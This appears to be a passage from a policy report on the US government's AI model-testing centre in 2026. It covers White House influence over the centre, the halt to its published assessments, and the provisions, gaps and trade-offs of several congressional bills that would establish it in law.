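A few days after the renaming order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes it as a team of four, led by Jay Clayton, that would coordinate the government's work on AI.

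On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but its statement mentioned the new Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisory council.

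Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that would embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that such institutions should have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. The arrangement also gives the president more control over the centre, which Lewis linked to agencies not lasting as long.

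Others see an opportunity, because officials who work closely with the White House may gain prominence and perhaps money. The Mythos episode strengthens this argument, because the people who decided it were mostly in or near the White House and the centre had little contact with them. A director who could take test results straight to the chief of staff would have had a better chance of affecting the outcome.

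The critics' fear is well founded, but much of what they fear had already happened months before anyone reported the new arrangement. The White House had removed a director in April, and the administration had stopped the assessments in June. The centre's place inside NIST did not prevent either action. Informal reporting may also leave few records, so if a finding changed before publication, Congress would find it harder to discover who had changed it.

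The promised money is also uncertain. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress decides how much the centre gets. Members of both parties wanted to give it more before the change, but they may become less willing if they think its findings now serve the president.

Britain moved its institute closer to the prime minister in July 2026, which seems to have strengthened it. But the government announced the change publicly and kept the institute's multi-year funding, and the institute went on publishing. The American centre had no permanent director and only $10 million a year, so it was much less able to resist pressure. The best sign of which reading is right will be whether the American centre resumes publishing assessments, including unfavourable ones of American models.

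### Name, text and function

The same office still exists under its third name. The 2025 renaming was the more important of the two because it came with a new mission. In 2026 the government renamed the centre because it was changing its word for the technology everywhere.

Lutnick rewrote the centre's mission in 2025 to drop individual rights and add the assessment of foreign models. The agreements with companies changed less, as far as outsiders can tell, but the public description of three of them is gone.

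The centre's function is harder to judge because a testing body does several jobs. It examines models, tells developers about flaws, advises the government and informs everyone else.

| Job | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Continuing in July, by the latest detailed account |
| Telling developers about flaws | Possible, but Anthropic and OpenAI credited it with none in their main system cards that summer |
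| Advising the government | Its tests seem to have had little influence on the Mythos decision |
| Informing the public about particular models | Stopped in June |
| Writing guidance on how to test | Continuing, with a new draft in November |

In the hypothetical Model Testing Office, a minister left the building open while the testing stopped. The American centre is closer to the reverse, because its staff kept testing but fewer people could use the results. Its function partly survived, which matters because a team that still has its skills and its access to companies could publish again within weeks if a new director or president allowed it. A government that had dismissed the team would need years to rebuild it.

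## Bills to write the US centre into law

The US testing centre exists only because a commerce secretary decided it should, and members of Congress from both parties have tried since 2024 to write it into law. None of their bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The bill that got furthest would have prevented only one of the administration's changes to the centre that year, the change of name.

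### Attempts since 2024

In April 2024, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to give what was then called the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July. In September, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would have created a similar centre. In October, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass such a law by the end of the year. Neither bill got a floor vote before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both lapsed.

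The same four senators tried again in February 2026 with the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952). It gives the centre 17 functions, from cataloguing test methods to listing occupations that need AI training. But its section on the centre authorises no money and doesn't mention a director.

In the U.S. House, the Republican Jay Obernolte helped write three proposals in less than eight weeks in 2026. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) came out in April with the Democrat Ted Lieu as lead sponsor. In early June, Obernolte and another Democrat, Lori Trahan, released a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Two weeks later, Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), which deals only with the centre.

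| Proposal | Money authorised for the centre | Expiry | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | No figure | None | Introduced in February 2026 |
| H.R. 8516 | $10 million for 2027 | After six years | Introduced in April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | After three years | Draft released in June 2026 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | After five years | Committee approval in June 2026 |

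The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send H.R. 9363 to the full House. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said in a statement from her office that she hoped the House would act before this Congress ends. But in mid-September St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bills did.

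Congress could also use the annual defence bill, as it did to pass the 2020 act behind the AI RMF. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one on forests, but none on AI. Any provision on the centre would have to be a section within one of these divisions.

### What H.R. 9363 contains

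The House Science Committee replaced the original bill with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) and added three amendments. The table covers the substitute's main clauses.

| Subject | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and place | A Center for AI Security and Innovation, inside NIST | Its internal structure |
| Director | The commerce secretary appoints a qualified person | Length of term and grounds for dismissal |
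| Functions | Test American and foreign AI systems, follow trends and support NIST's work on standards | How many systems to test, and how often |
| Systems covered | The director publishes a definition within 180 days, in coordination with White House, intelligence and cybersecurity officials | The definition |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary, for classified or unclassified tests | Whether any company signs one |
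| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations | Whether to publish any |
| Confidentiality | Companies' information stays secret unless they consent | Whether test results count as companies' information |
| Regulatory use | No government in the US may use that information to regulate the company | The same question about test results |
| Hiring | Up to 15 experts, paid up to the vice president's salary | Whether the limit also applies to ordinary staff |
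| Money | Up to $20 million a year | What Congress actually provides each year |
| Leaving NIST | The secretary "may" study the idea | Whether to do the study |

Suppose a developer lets the centre test an unreleased model under this bill, and the model turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital networks. The centre could tell the developer and send its assessment directly to the National Security Council. It could not delay the release, because the bill gives the director no regulatory power. Before warning hospitals, the centre would have to decide how much of its finding came from information the developer supplied, because it would need the developer's consent to publish that part.

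The clause on regulatory use could matter even more. It gives companies a reason to cooperate with testing, but it could also stop officials from acting on what the tests find. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable soon after the centre had apparently tested them. Had H.R. 9363 been law, Anthropic could have argued that the department was unlawfully using information from voluntary testing to regulate it. The department could have replied that the test results were the government's own.

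The hiring limit is ambiguous too. The bill caps appointments "under this subsection" at 15, but the subsection also covers the centre's ordinary employees. The drafters probably meant the cap to apply only to the highly paid experts, but a secretary who wanted a tiny centre could apply it to ordinary employees as well.

The original U.S. House of Representatives bill required the director to consult AI developers and then publish standards, guidelines and best practices. The text that replaced it in committee dropped both duties, although the committee's summary described the replacement as making "conforming and technical changes". NIST could still publish guidance under its other powers, but the bill would no longer require it to.

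The three successful amendments added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that carry out AI research. Members withdrew four others, which would have added child safety assessments, allowed the centre to hire as many experts as it needed, dealt with loan repayment, and raised the budget to $100 million a year.

Obernolte proposed the higher budget and called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. But he conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. The unanimous vote therefore shows that members agreed the centre should exist, though they agreed much less about its size.

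### The draft with $100 million and licensed auditors

Twenty million dollars would double the centre's present budget, but the UK institute has about $88 million a year. The Great American AI Act would give the US centre slightly more than that. It would also give the centre a part in enforcing the law, which H.R. 9363 would not.

The draft covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had over $50 million in revenue the year before. Those with more than $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as in California. The centre would then oversee outside auditors:

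1. It sets their qualifications, standards of practice and rules on conflicts of interest, and licenses those that meet them.
2. A licensed auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and whether its precautions are adequate.
3. The auditor's report goes to the centre, which can refer a suspected violation to the attorney general.
4. The centre publishes periodic summaries of the findings, and can suspend or revoke the licence of an auditor that breaks the rules.

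A developer that broke the transparency rules could pay up to $1 million per day of violation. Licensing would also address a weakness of the 2026 White House accord, under which companies choose their own auditors and nobody checks them. The auditors' task would still be hard, because the draft treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about that.

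The draft also repeats the ban on using companies' information to regulate them, even though the centre is meant to send audit findings to the attorney general. A company facing a penalty would probably argue that the ban covers its audit report, so Congress would need to add an exception.

The centre could charge fees to auditors and large developers, and keep the money in a separate Treasury account that it could spend without a new vote in Congress. This is the strongest budget protection in any of the four proposals. But an office that relies on fees from a handful of companies may hesitate to offend them. The draft reduces this risk by limiting fees to the centre's costs and requiring it to set them through public rulemaking.

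The draft's breadth makes it harder to pass. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, which many state governments oppose. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. H.R. 9363 avoids both disputes because it does not address state laws or set rules for companies.

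### The events of 2026 under H.R. 9363

If H.R. 9363 had been law throughout 2026, most of the year would probably have gone the same way.

| Event | Effect of H.R. 9363 | Clause that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The White House removed the director after four days | None | A fixed term with limits on dismissal |
| The Commerce Department took down its description of three testing agreements | None | A duty to publish the main terms of each agreement |
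| The centre stopped publishing assessments | Almost none | A duty to publish, with limited exceptions |
| Officials were asked to report informally to the White House | Little | A written reporting line and a ban on outside changes to findings |
| The centre became CAISSI | Prevented | Already in the bill |

Trump's renaming order exempted terms set by statute, so a name set by the bill would have been safe from it. But the bill uses a different name from the one the centre had in early 2026, so passing it would also have renamed the centre. The bill's final clause, which updates a table of contents, still uses the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

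A fixed term alone would have offered little protection. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term under federal law, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have made such limits harder to defend, at least for the heads of powerful agencies. An official who only tests and advises may be easier to protect. Congress could also adopt the more modest rule it uses for the Census Bureau, where the president must give Congress written reasons 60 days before removing the director. That rule wouldn't have saved Collin Burns's job, but it would have required the White House to explain its decision to Congress first.

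A duty to publish would have made the most practical difference. H.R. 9363 lets the director decide whether to publish. A director who wanted to publish could cite the law, but the administration could then appoint someone who didn't want to. A stronger clause would require the centre to publish a summary of methods and results within, say, 90 days of each test. The centre could leave out details that would help attackers, provided it told Congress what it had withheld and why.

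The car industry shows how publishing test results can work. ABC News notes that federal researchers crash cars, analyse the damage and share the data with the public. Carmakers can't prevent this, because the government can buy a car like anyone else. AI developers can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and a promise to publish bad results would give them a reason to refuse. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring publication only for models already on sale. The centre can test those without the company's permission, as it did in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek.

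The bill encourages contact with the White House. It entitles the director to join any interagency discussion of AI policy that the White House convenes. That might have given Chris Fall, the director in June, a stronger claim to take part in the decision on Mythos. It would not have prevented the autumn's informal reporting or required anyone to record it.

Two of the other bills come closer. H.R. 8516 would apply federal scientific integrity rules to the centre and let staff report violations anonymously, which would help if somebody altered a finding. S. 3952 would let only the centre and the company concerned see material the company marked as confidential. Under that rule, White House officials could have asked for the centre's conclusions but not the company's secrets. The rule would also make it harder to share urgent evidence with the NSA, so it would need an exception for emergencies.

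Finally, a separate budget would protect the centre from being underfunded. H.R. 9363 authorises the centre's funding to the commerce secretary, whereas the Great American draft authorises it to the centre itself. Neither obliges Congress to provide the money, and only the fees in the Great American draft wouldn't depend on the yearly budget.

### Should a testing office be shielded from politics?

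People who want to insulate the centre argue that its work takes years. Testers have to build secure systems, earn developers' trust and compare new models with old ones, and each change of direction wastes some of that work. Lewis found that agencies created by statute last longer, which supports their case, but the finding doesn't show that a statute keeps an agency's work steady.

Supporters of the bills also argue that a statute would help the centre recruit, because researchers who give up much higher salaries to join the government want to know that the office will still exist in two years. This is plausible, but the UK institute has hired more than 100 technical staff without a statute. Generous funding for several years and consistent support from ministers may attract people just as well.

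The argument about a hostile administration is stronger. If the centre were established by statute, a president who wanted to close it would need Congress to agree, or would have to weaken it in ways that Congress could question. The statute would also protect a centre that suited the current president from the next one, which may help explain why Republicans and Democrats could vote for the same bill.

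The most serious objection is democratic. Voters choose a president partly to change what agencies do, and unelected experts can be wrong or pursue their own agenda. How much risk society should accept is a political choice, and an office that voters can't influence shouldn't make it.

This objection applies much less to measurement, because whether a model can break into a test network doesn't depend on who won the election. Congress could let the secretary set the centre's priorities, publicly and in writing, but forbid anyone outside the centre to change a result. McEntarfer's dismissal shows the limits and the value of such a division. The president could remove the head of the statistics bureau, but its staff kept publishing the jobs figures.

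The division is imperfect because a secretary can still influence what the public learns by choosing what to test. If a secretary asked only for tests of Chinese models, every result could be accurate, but the public would learn nothing about American ones. H.R. 9363 partly guards against this by requiring evaluations of systems from both the United States and its adversaries. But publication is optional, so the centre could test both and release only the Chinese results.

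Another objection is that AI changes too fast for legislation. The Great American draft has this problem because only Congress could update its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if training became more efficient. H.R. 9363 addresses this by letting the director define a covered system and revise the definition at any time. Its list of security threats, which includes jailbreaks and model theft, also allows for new ones.

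Keeping technical detail out of the statute makes that detail easier to improve, but also easier to weaken. A director under pressure could define covered systems so narrowly that few American models qualified. Congress could require a public draft, time for comments and written reasons for each change to the definition. This would delay revisions by a few months. That delay is reasonable for a definition but would be too long for the test questions, which the centre should be free to change whenever it needs to.

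Some people who want stronger oversight have the opposite worry, that Congress will pass a weak law and consider the matter settled. H.R. 9363 would make voluntary testing and optional publication the official model. The bill would take no regulatory power from the centre, which has none now, but it would place a new limit on how federal agencies and states could use information given to the centre by developers for regulatory purposes. California, for example, might be unable to use such information even if it showed that a developer had broken its own safety framework.

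Sunset clauses are one way to address both worries, because they force Congress to reconsider a law before it expires. Three of the four proposals have one. If they took effect in January 2027, the Great American draft's section on the centre would expire in January 2030, H.R. 9363's in January 2032 and H.R. 8516's in January 2033. All three dates fall within the next presidential term. A president who disliked the centre could veto a renewal, and wouldn't need to if one chamber failed to pass it. The centre could then continue only at the commerce secretary's discretion, as it does today.

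A sunset clause therefore gives up some of the durability that a statute is meant to provide, because the law could lapse without a vote, as Canada's AI bill did. Such clauses have a mixed record in the US. Congress has renewed the fees that drug companies pay for reviews of new medicines every five years since 1992, helped by an industry that wants quick reviews. But a widely supported 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress missed the deadline during a government shutdown. The Great American draft would renew that law.

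A review date is safer for the centre than a sunset clause because the law stays in force. Congress could order an independent evaluation every three years and require its committees to hold a hearing on the results. Legislators could ignore the evaluation, however, so a review date puts less pressure on them. Congress could also combine the two by making the centre permanent and setting an expiry date only for the provisions legislators are least sure about, such as the limit on regulatory use and the cap on hiring.
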